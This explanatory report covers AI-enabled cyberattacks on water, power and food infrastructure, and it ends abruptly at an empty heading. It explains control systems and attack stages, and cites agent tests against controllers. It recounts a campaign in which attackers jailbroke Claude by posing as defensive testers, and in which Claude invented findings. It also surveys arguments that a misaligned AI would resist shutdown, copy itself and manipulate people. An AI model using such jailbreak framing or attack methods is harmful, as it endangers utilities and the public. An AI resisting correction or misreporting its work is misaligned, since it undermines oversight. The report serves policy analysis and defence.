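# AI-enabled attacks on water, energy and food infrastructure: how real the near-term risk is, and how it figures in arguments over AI regulation

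## How infrastructure is controlled and what an AI-enabled attack is

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm public health, safety or the economy, such as water, power, fuel and food supply. Computers run most of it, and people have attacked those computers for years. The newer worry is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in these attacks. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sam Sabin, Axios, August 2026) describes a wave of attacks on utilities that has raised doubts about how ready the utilities are.

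People disagree about how real that danger is in the near term, meaning the next two to three years (to about the end of 2029), and how much it should count when governments decide how to regulate AI. Some believe AI will soon help attackers do great harm to water, power or food supplies, and that this is reason enough to act even if humanity is in no danger of extinction. Others believe extinction is the danger that matters most and that lesser threats draw attention away from it. Sceptics of the AI industry reply that such warnings help AI companies win rules that suit them, a form of regulatory capture. Still others blame old, weak security, which would need fixing even if language models didn't exist.

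Much of this disagreement turns on what an intruder can do once inside a plant, and that depends on how the plant works.

### A water plant and its computers

A water treatment plant might draw water from a river, filter it, add chlorine and pump it to a town. Its sensors measure properties such as flow, pressure, cloudiness, acidity and remaining chlorine (WaterWorld, *What is operational technology (OT)?*). Each reading goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that operates pumps, valves, heaters or switches. The controller continually compares readings with a target, the set point, and adjusts the equipment automatically. If chlorine at the outlet drops below its set point, the controller speeds up the dosing pump, then slows it when the level recovers. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology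 (OT) Security* (2023) and says each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

Operators follow all this on control-room screens, which show tank levels and alarms and let them change a set point or stop a pump. The software also gathers data from pump stations and storage tanks miles away. Staff can still go and read a gauge or test a sample, but they mostly rely on the screens, so an intruder who falsifies the display can hide a change from them.

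Other devices limit what a bad command can do. A hardware limiter on the chlorine pump caps the dose whatever the control software commands. Opsio, a firm that sells security services, says well-designed water plants already have such limiters, but this doesn't show how many plants have them. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants use separate safety systems, with their own sensors and logic, that bring the process to a safe state when a reading passes a threshold. Engineers used to keep these systems physically apart from the ordinary controls. Some newer ones communicate with the controls, and *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) warned that putting both on one network greatly reduces the work an attacker has to do.

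NIST advises utilities to design systems that can step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more human involvement, and then to manual operation. Manual operation worked at a Pennsylvania pumping station in 2023, when operators ran the station by hand after intruders hijacked a controller, according to the newsletter writer Nathan Hammer. But it requires enough staff who know how to do it. Hammer also observes that remote logins let two people run a plant that once needed six, which also leaves fewer people to take over by hand.

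The sensors, controllers, control-room software and the network between them are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The plant's billing system, email and staff laptops are information technology (IT). According to NIST, IT components last three to five years, while OT lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer. Operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead to install a security update. Many older devices lack encryption or password protection and don't have the spare computing power to add it. At those rates, a utility replaces about a quarter of its OT in three years, so most of the controllers that attackers could reach in 2029 are already in place.

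OT was once isolated. Utilities have since connected it to their office networks and the outside world, because managers want live production data, equipment makers want to service machines remotely and operators want to check the plant from home. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners explain how to do this safely in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (January 2026). They say outside connections should end in a buffer zone between the networks, where an intermediary machine relays and records the traffic, so that nobody outside reaches a controller directly. The agencies describe these principles as goals, not minimum requirements. The US Environmental Protection Agency warns in *Assessing if a Water & Wastewater System has Operational Technology* (2024) that a system with no internet link may still be vulnerable, and it counts even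 an occasional connection to a computer as a source of risk.

### From intrusion to physical harm

An intruder who wants to hurt people through this plant must get into the office network, cross to the control network, change something that affects the process, and maintain the dangerous condition long enough to cause harm.

Attackers often need only a stolen password or a malicious email attachment to get into the office network. A second login check blocks many attempts to use stolen passwords, and alert staff can remove an intruder they notice in time. Many intruders also choose to go no further. Assante and Lee point out that spying is often worth more to an attacker than destruction, and that criminals look for information they can turn into money. An office break-in can still halt a service, because the owner may shut it down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021.

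To reach the control network, an attacker must get past firewalls and the buffer zone, then work out what is on the other side. *Webs of Deception* (Niskin, 2025) contrasts the people who maintain a plant, and often live near it, with attackers who must discover and map it from afar. Mapping also risks detection. Assante and Lee note that merely probing for devices can knock fragile equipment offline, and an unexplained fault may prompt staff to investigate.

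Some plants leave a controller reachable from the internet, which lets an attacker skip both of these steps. Assante and Lee described this shortcut in 2015, and attackers still look for it. Five US agencies warned in NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were searching for exposed controllers in water, energy, food and other sectors.

Gaining access to a controller is not enough to cause harm. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real controllers wired to simulated processes, describes two ways an attacker's change can fail. The controller may accept a change that has no effect on the process, or its own program may overwrite the new value. In the water plant, a number that looks like the chlorine dose might be a copy kept for the display, or a result that the controller recalculates on its next cycle.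 To tell the difference, an attacker needs to understand both the process and the engineers' design choices. Assante and Lee expect serious attackers to study stolen plans, develop an attack for that one site and test it on similar equipment, which they may have to buy, so the attack can come long after the break-in. Stopping a system is much easier than making it cause a particular kind of damage.

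Sustained physical impact means that an attacker causes a harmful physical condition and maintains it, rather than merely gaining access to a controller. Suppose the intruder finds the right value and raises the chlorine dose. The limiter caps the pump, a downstream sensor sets off an alarm, water already in the storage tank dilutes the excess, and an operator switches to manual. The attacker has to defeat or outlast all of these, perhaps while feeding false readings to the screens. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents often failed at this point. Of 240 runs, 62 changed a relevant value without maintaining the harmful condition, while 75 maintained it. Wyman, in a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, concludes that because the worst effects of a control-system attack are physical, physical layers of protection can reduce the risk even when the digital ones fail.

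Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the four stages, and the stages are independent. One attempt in sixteen would then succeed. If the chance at each stage rose to 80 per cent, about two attempts in five would succeed. If the utility has left a controller on the internet, two of the stages drop out, and even an attacker with a 50 per cent chance at each remaining stage would succeed one time in four. Real stages are not independent, since a crew that is good at one tends to be good at the others. But the example still illustrates two ways AI could raise the danger, by improving the odds at some stage or by letting attackers try many more plants.

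### Three roles for AI

In an AI-assisted attack, people run the operation and use AI for part of the work, such as writing code or mapping a network. The attackers in the NSA advisory had AI write scripts for use against controllers. AI can also help plan attacks. The security firm Frenos found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans against industrial systems in about nine out of ten attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Frenos stressed that it had not shown a model choosing targets or carrying out a plan without human direction.

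AI can also carry out an attack under human direction, with a person choosing the target and approving the most important steps. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran its October 2026 laboratory tests this way, requiring its models to get approval before they exploited a flaw or did anything with a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an AI developer's account of a real intrusion in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people stepped in only at critical decisions.

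In an autonomous attack, an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the steps without human direction. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested came close to this. They received a controller's address and a harmful goal, and had to work out how to communicate with the controller and what to change, but people had chosen the target and supplied the access.

These roles are not sharply separated. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) sets out six levels of autonomy, adapted from those used for self-driving cars, and places most security tools of that time somewhere in the middle. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without its user, from capability, which is how well it performs. The two can vary independently, so a very capable agent may still wait for approval at every step.

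Real cases are hard to classify for the same reason. As of February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded no known real-world attack that a general-purpose AI system had conducted from end to end. On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that it had responded to numerous incidents involving software that uses language models to automate stages of an attack, some of them at infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the agency's judgement that these tools add speed and scale, the "many more plants" half of the sum above, but don't change the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target.

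An AI assistant lowers the skill an attacker needs, an executor saves labour, and an autonomous agent would allow more attacks without more attackers. In each role, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with other available tools. An attacker gains very little by having AI write a script that was already free to download.

Attacks on the AI that utilities use are distinct from AI-enabled attacks. CISA's categories, as SecurityWeek reported them in 2024, are attacks that use AI, attacks that target AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from several countries, plants use predictive models near the machinery, for instance to spot a failing pump, and language models mostly for office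 work. An attacker could tamper with the data a model relies on or hide instructions in text it processes, and could attempt either without using AI. AI-assisted attacks can also hit plants that use no AI.

### A scale of harm

"Catastrophe" can mean a town without water for a week or human extinction, and people arguing about infrastructure can easily shift from one meaning to the other. This report uses five levels of severity to distinguish them.

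| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Repair costs and lost staff time; customers notice little | A defaced operator screen |
| Local disruption | One town or plant loses a service, or receives an unsafe one, for hours or days | A notice to boil tap water |
| Regional emergency | Many towns lose a service for days or longer and need outside help; some people may die | A long power cut that stops water treatment across a region |
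| Mass casualties | Hundreds of deaths or more | Poisoned water that reaches many homes before anyone notices |
| Extinction | Nobody survives | Far beyond an attack on any one utility |

Oklahoma DEQ, a state environmental regulator, lists ways a cyberattack could affect a water system. Most would count as local disruption, such as too little water for firefighters, boil-water alerts, and untreated water bypassing the plant. The list also includes chemical overdosing, which could be more severe if nobody caught it. Events can also become more severe by spreading. NIST describes how a communications failure on the power grid could grow into a wide blackout that stops water treatment, wastewater collection and fuel pipelines together.

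Severe harm short of extinction means many deaths or billions of dollars in losses from which society recovers. It includes mass casualties and the costliest regional emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would also apply to smaller disasters. It would let the government order the largest AI systems shut down after a catastrophe. According to Hammer, the threshold is ten deaths or $100 million in damage, which a severe poisoning in one town could reach.

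## The case that extinction is the danger that matters most

On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement. They called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, asked governments to confront this risk while also dealing with immediate ones such as malicious use.

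The sentence contained no argument, but Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) gave one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that conflict with ours and would easily win the conflict. A year later the idea reached a far larger public when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the company, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

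### Why extinction would outweigh other harms

A town can recover from poisoned water, and a country can recover from a long blackout and build a better grid afterwards, but extinction would leave nobody to recover or learn from it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, say that if superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds people at almost every mental task) poses a risk of extinction, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

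Some holders of this view worry about a permanent loss of control as much as about death. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" in *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects that outcome if anyone builds superintelligence without better ways to align its goals with what people want. He adds that most people could then die, a weaker claim than Hubinger's. Loss of control is hard to place on the five-level scale of harm because its permanence makes it terrible whatever the death toll.

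A rough calculation illustrates why people who hold this view think extinction outweighs the other dangers. A 10 per cent chance of losing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Suppose that attacks on utilities killed 1,000 people a year for a decade, or 10,000 in all. The attacks would be the larger expected loss only if the chance of extinction over that decade were below about one in 800,000. Including future generations would widen the gap.

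Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. The calculation above avoids that problem because it uses no infinities, but it does need a probability, which nobody knows how to measure. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, but he also says that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The median estimate in a 2023 survey of experts, cited by New Humanist, was 5 per cent, but this was the chance of either extinction or permanent disempowerment within a hundred years, assuming that someone achieves superintelligence.

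The calculation also ranks dangers, but not the measures that might reduce them. An engineer can say what a limiter on a chlorine pump will prevent, but it is much harder to say how far a given law would reduce a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Even someone who accepts that figure might therefore spend any additional money on the limiter.

### Why rules against misuse would not be enough

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could lead to extinction. In one, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance by making a biological weapon. In the other, which they say gets more attention in the literature, an AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests.

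The argument for the second route starts from the difficulty of specifying what we want, which means an AI may end up with a goal we did not intend. Whatever its goal, the AI will be better able to achieve it if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and acquires resources, so it has a reason to resist when people try to correct it. If it has also improved itself until it can plan and persuade better than they can, it will probably succeed.

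Many rules against misuse rely on a model refusing a criminal's request, or on its developer cutting off a dangerous customer. When the model itself is the adversary, there is no criminal to refuse or customer to cut off. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares says that the solutions for superintelligence are therefore quite different from those for AI-enabled bioterrorism, though he grants some overlap.

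A limiter on a chlorine pump protects against a rogue AI as well as a human attacker. But it protects only one pump, and only from one kind of attack, and an AI that had escaped control could look for other ways to cause harm. This is why MIRI wants to halt the development of more capable general AI.

### A lesser harm, a warning or a weapon

Attacks on infrastructure come into this argument in three ways, and its supporters disagree about all of them.

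An attack on infrastructure is a lesser harm than extinction. Soares calls job loss and bioterrorism real issues, and would presumably say the same of a poisoned water supply. He objects to allies who privately fear extinction but talk about smaller dangers because these sound more respectable. He thinks listeners notice the insincerity. He also recalls dinners at which someone raised AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that self-improving AI was a much more urgent fear. Hendrycks, by contrast, would address the immediate and extreme risks together.

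An attack might also be a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that frightens people into preventing the larger one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay from mid-2026 that supports MIRI's halt, assesses how well an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure would work as one. People would notice such an attack if it interrupted daily life. The Colonial Pipeline shutdown led to queues and panic buying in the United States. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid was technically more impressive, but it cut power to about 230,000 people for only a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security community.

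According to the essay, even a memorable attack probably would not turn people against AI development. People may get used to attacks that worsen gradually. If a hostile state is responsible, most of the anger will go to that state. AI companies can also answer that the same abilities are needed for defence, as Anthropic did in 2025 after attackers misused its model. CISA's November 2026 announcement gives some support to the worry that people will get used to attacks, since it concerned numerous incidents rather than one shocking event.

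Yudkowsky and Soares give a further reason for doubt in *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website. They argue that any AI disaster we survive will come from a much weaker system than the one they fear, so people may draw the wrong lesson from it. They accept that politicians could use a minor catastrophe to ban superintelligence, much as some American officials used the September 11 attacks to pursue an invasion of Iraq that they already wanted. The campaigner Holly Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, rejects the hope that smaller disasters will bring easy support. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues, by contrast, that warnings now look more likely than Yudkowsky once assumed, partly because AI's abilities have developed so unevenly. The two sides disagree less in practice, since Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to have their response ready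 before any warning comes.

Finally, an AI that has escaped control could use infrastructure to harm people or to protect itself. Axios includes a cyberattack that "cripples humanity's infrastructure" among the things a rogue AI might do. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might instead embed itself so deeply in power grids and financial networks that people couldn't shut it down without disrupting their own society. Since the AI would need electricity, embedding itself in the grid seems more useful to it than attacking the grid.

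### What RAND found

RAND, an American research organisation, examined in 2025 whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. It considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

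The team first considered nuclear war. It thought some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, because the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that isolated themselves.

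The third scenario was climate change. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and a few hundred megatons of them could leave nowhere habitable. That is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year.

The RAND team could not rule out extinction by pathogens or by manufactured gases, but it concluded that neither could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after the society that maintained it had collapsed. RAND's report, in passages that The Sociable quotes, adds that a capable adversary might combine several methods.

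The same reasoning applies to a blackout, though it was not among the scenarios. Vermeer's team expected some people to survive even a full nuclear exchange, which would presumably destroy many power stations along with the cities around them. A long blackout would do less damage. It might kill huge numbers of people who depend on pumped water, refrigerated medicine and delivered food, but it would do little to those who already live without a grid. It would also cut off an attacking AI's own power. AI Impacts points out that people run the power plants AI needs, so an AI that killed everybody today would probably doom itself. For a blackout to end in extinction, something else would have to find and kill the survivors while the AI kept its own power running.

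Infrastructure matters more in RAND's third scenario, where an AI would need to run chemical plants secretly for a long time, which is much harder than shutting them down.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND asked the wrong question, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. The paper argues that an AI that gained control in this way could cause extinction later. This is a fair criticism of using RAND's study as reassurance about loss of control. The example is less convincing, because the Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country, and the Observatory doesn't establish what an AI would use in place of an army. Its suggestions, such as hiring people with stolen money,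 are possible but untested at anything like that scale. The objection also doesn't affect the point about blackouts, since a blackout alone wouldn't give an AI control over anyone.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Richards and colleagues think that focusing on extinction draws attention away from present harms. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and that researchers and the public have limited attention, so a new global priority must take something from the others. They list cybersecurity among the priorities likely to lose out, which would include protecting utilities from attack. They also worry that rules designed to prevent extinction could make other problems worse. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might make sense against a rogue superintelligence but could hinder efforts to keep AI transparent and prevent monopolies.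 Other critics add that talk of extinction serves AI companies, a claim that rests on separate evidence.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that they looked for the displacement and found little evidence of it. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains that better than fear of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They also cite Erich Grunewald, who found in 2023 that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that funders were still supporting organisations in the field.

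This reply rebuts the claim that present harms lost attention outright. It can't show how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. Their evidence also predates September 2026, when extinction became a subject for millions of people, and none of it concerns water or power companies. Soares's advice is also in tension with their reply. He warns that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar issues to superintelligence, so he treats attention as scarce, much as Richards and colleagues do.

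### Would people notice and intervene?

The other common objection is that an AI would have to pass many checkpoints before it could kill everyone, and people could stop it at any of them. Richards and colleagues emphasise how much AI depends on people, who mine its metals, make its chips, and build its data centres and power stations. Until machines do all of that, a superintelligence would have good reason to keep humanity alive, and full automation would take a long time and be visible as it happened. Eric Schmidt, once Google's chief executive, made a simpler version of the argument in 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, mainly through misuse.

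Swoboda and colleagues answer that the checkpoints after superintelligence exists offer little protection. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into networks and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down. Much of this follows from their definition of superintelligence, since a machine that is by definition better than we are at planning and persuasion would be able to get past us. The definition doesn't tell us whether anyone will build such a machine, or whether its intelligence would make up for having no repair crews of its own. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed among the questions the book leaves unsettled.

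An AI's dependence on people protects them less than Richards and colleagues suggest, though, because it gives the AI a reason to keep people alive but not to leave them in charge.

The reply is stronger on the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system at all. People would have to recognise the danger in time and then agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues point out that new abilities have surprised developers before, that researchers still understand little about how their models work, and that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for in 2023. The companies had much to lose by stopping and no assurance that their rivals would stop too. A law, such as the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, could bind all the companies in one country but not developers abroad.

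## The case that warnings of attack serve regulatory capture

Laws that restrain AI companies can also protect them from competition. Some critics think the largest developers publicise dangers, including cyberattacks, to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The accusation draws on a theory economists developed in the 1970s and 1980s to explain rules on trucks, oil and alcohol.

### How a rule can serve the companies it binds

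The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

A government subsidy attracts new firms, which then share the money, while a rule that keeps new firms out protects everyone already in the business. Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would seek such a rule and would also try to hold back substitutes for its product, as butter producers wanted to do with margarine.

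One of Stigler's examples came from the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where the average rail journey was long, since trucks threatened the railways less there. He also found looser limits where the roads were better. Both public concern about road damage and the railways' wish to hold back a competitor apparently influenced these limits.

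Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, argues in ProMarket that Stigler claimed too much. He objects that companies in the same industry often want different rules, and that the theory can't easily explain why the United States scrapped much of its regulation of trucking and airlines in the 1970s and early 1980s. Stigler also noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

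Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), recalled that companies did not always oppose the costly rules he reviewed for the US government. He compared the companies to supporters of laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, did so because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

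Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers care most about the details of a rule. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but not a ban on drinking it. He also described how the timber company Weyerhaeuser profited from rules that protected the northern spotted owl. The rules restricted logging on 320,000 acres of the company's land, but they also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, which drove up the price of timber. Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter earnings rose 81 per cent, though this is not evidence about whether the owl needed protecting.

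A safety rule can therefore do some good and still reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones. The banking rules that Congress passed in 2010 to make banks safer led many smaller banks to leave the business.

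### From a warning to a smaller market

The AI version of the theory has three steps, each of which can fail. First, a company publicises a danger. Legislators then respond with rules that are costly to follow or that limit open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Finally, smaller rivals drop out.

The company's publicity matters only if legislators act because of its warning, and not because of what they hear from security agencies, independent researchers or victims. The theory can hold even if the danger is real and the company has no plan to capture regulation, since a company that sincerely fears an attack may still benefit from the law that follows.

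The capture argument also requires the law to hurt small rivals more than large ones. Suppose testing and paperwork cost every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. Exempting the start-up removes this disadvantage. A law could also protect companies that sell paid models by limiting open-weight models, which are a cheap substitute. A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so a rule that requires either would prevent open release by a company of any size.

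Finally, the law itself must drive the rivals out. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that most small developers would be absent from the market for such models whatever the law required. The company that gave the warning must also gain more from losing competitors than it spends on complying.

### Ng and Sacks accuse the AI companies

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made this accusation in October 2023, five months after AI executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. He said some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of extinction, Business Insider reported. In his view, lobbyists were using this fear as a "weapon" to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. He particularly opposed licensing requirements for developers, which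 he called a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He did support "thoughtful regulation".

Ng complained about warnings of extinction, which nobody can observe in advance. Cyberattacks leave evidence, so warnings about them are easier to check.

In an October 2025 post, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described himself as "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory, according to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. The word "strategy" implies intent,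 which the theory of regulatory capture does not require and which makes Sacks's claim harder to prove.

A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) by citing SB 53, a California law that the company had supported. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that Anthropic would gain nothing by harming start-ups, because tens of thousands of them use its products. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such thresholds protect them.

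The exemption answers the fixed-cost argument fairly well, because the hypothetical $5 million bill would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company at the threshold. It answers the argument about open-weight models less well. Some companies that release these models are too large to be exempt, and a start-up that builds on a free model would suffer if the model's developer stopped releasing new ones.

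Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026. Amodei, responding to criticism on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. He also said he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Sacks then objected that a regulatory agency would leave models queueing for approval and handicap the United States against China. He called such an agency a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Queues would delay Anthropic's models too, so his objection is more an argument against regulation in general than evidence of capture.

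Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, thinks regulation and competition can coexist. San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. But opening a restaurant takes far less money than training a leading AI model. Restaurant rules also don't stop chefs from giving away recipes, whereas open-source developers fear that AI rules could stop them from giving away their models.

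### The espionage report of November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that attackers had used Claude in a spying campaign, which it attributed with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* later cited this intrusion as an example of AI carrying out most of an attack.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations. The group behind it targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The group was seeking information, and Anthropic described no attempt to damage or stop machinery.

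People chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. They told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Claude then explored the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data by its value to spies.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. People also approved the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and decided what data to take. In a shorter public summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures labour, and the small human share included choosing the victims and deciding when to escalate. Claude was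 carrying out the attack under human direction, so Anthropic's description of a large cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention" suggests more independence than Claude had.

Claude also overstated its findings, sometimes invented data, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In its summary, Anthropic first put Claude's speed at thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

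On the day of the announcement, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote that AI was "going to destroy us" sooner than people think unless the country made regulating it "a national priority tomorrow", according to Common Dreams. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said they were using "dubious studies" to have open-source models "regulated out of existence", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

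A company publicised a danger and a legislator called for regulation, which fits the theory of regulatory capture. But Murphy's post didn't propose a particular rule, and Anthropic recommended sharing information about threats, improving detection and strengthening safeguards, not limiting open-weight models. The attackers used a closed model, whose developer could at least see their activity and ban their accounts. Supporters of restricting open-weight models could argue that the next attackers would switch to them, but the incident doesn't establish that.

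Security researchers made the more practical complaint that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. Reports on intrusions typically include these traces, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, which other defenders can search for on their own networks. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont objected to the omission, and Daniel Card, who works in the same field, called the report a "marketing stunt". The Stack quotes another consultant, who judged it "90% Flex 10% Value", and contrasts the report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity also believed that a group linked to China was using language models, but its report included indicators.

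Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that Claude had been so capable, because he had never found AI models nearly so cooperative. Others questioned the attribution to China, for which Anthropic gave no technical basis. The company stood by its report and said it had not published all of its evidence, according to IBTimes UK.

These are good reasons to doubt the details, but the campaign was probably real. A company that invented one would risk being contradicted by the authorities it claimed to have notified, and would have little reason to admit that most of the break-ins failed and that its model made things up. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is less certain, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and the company described its method of estimation only in general terms.

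### The launch of Claude Mythos Preview

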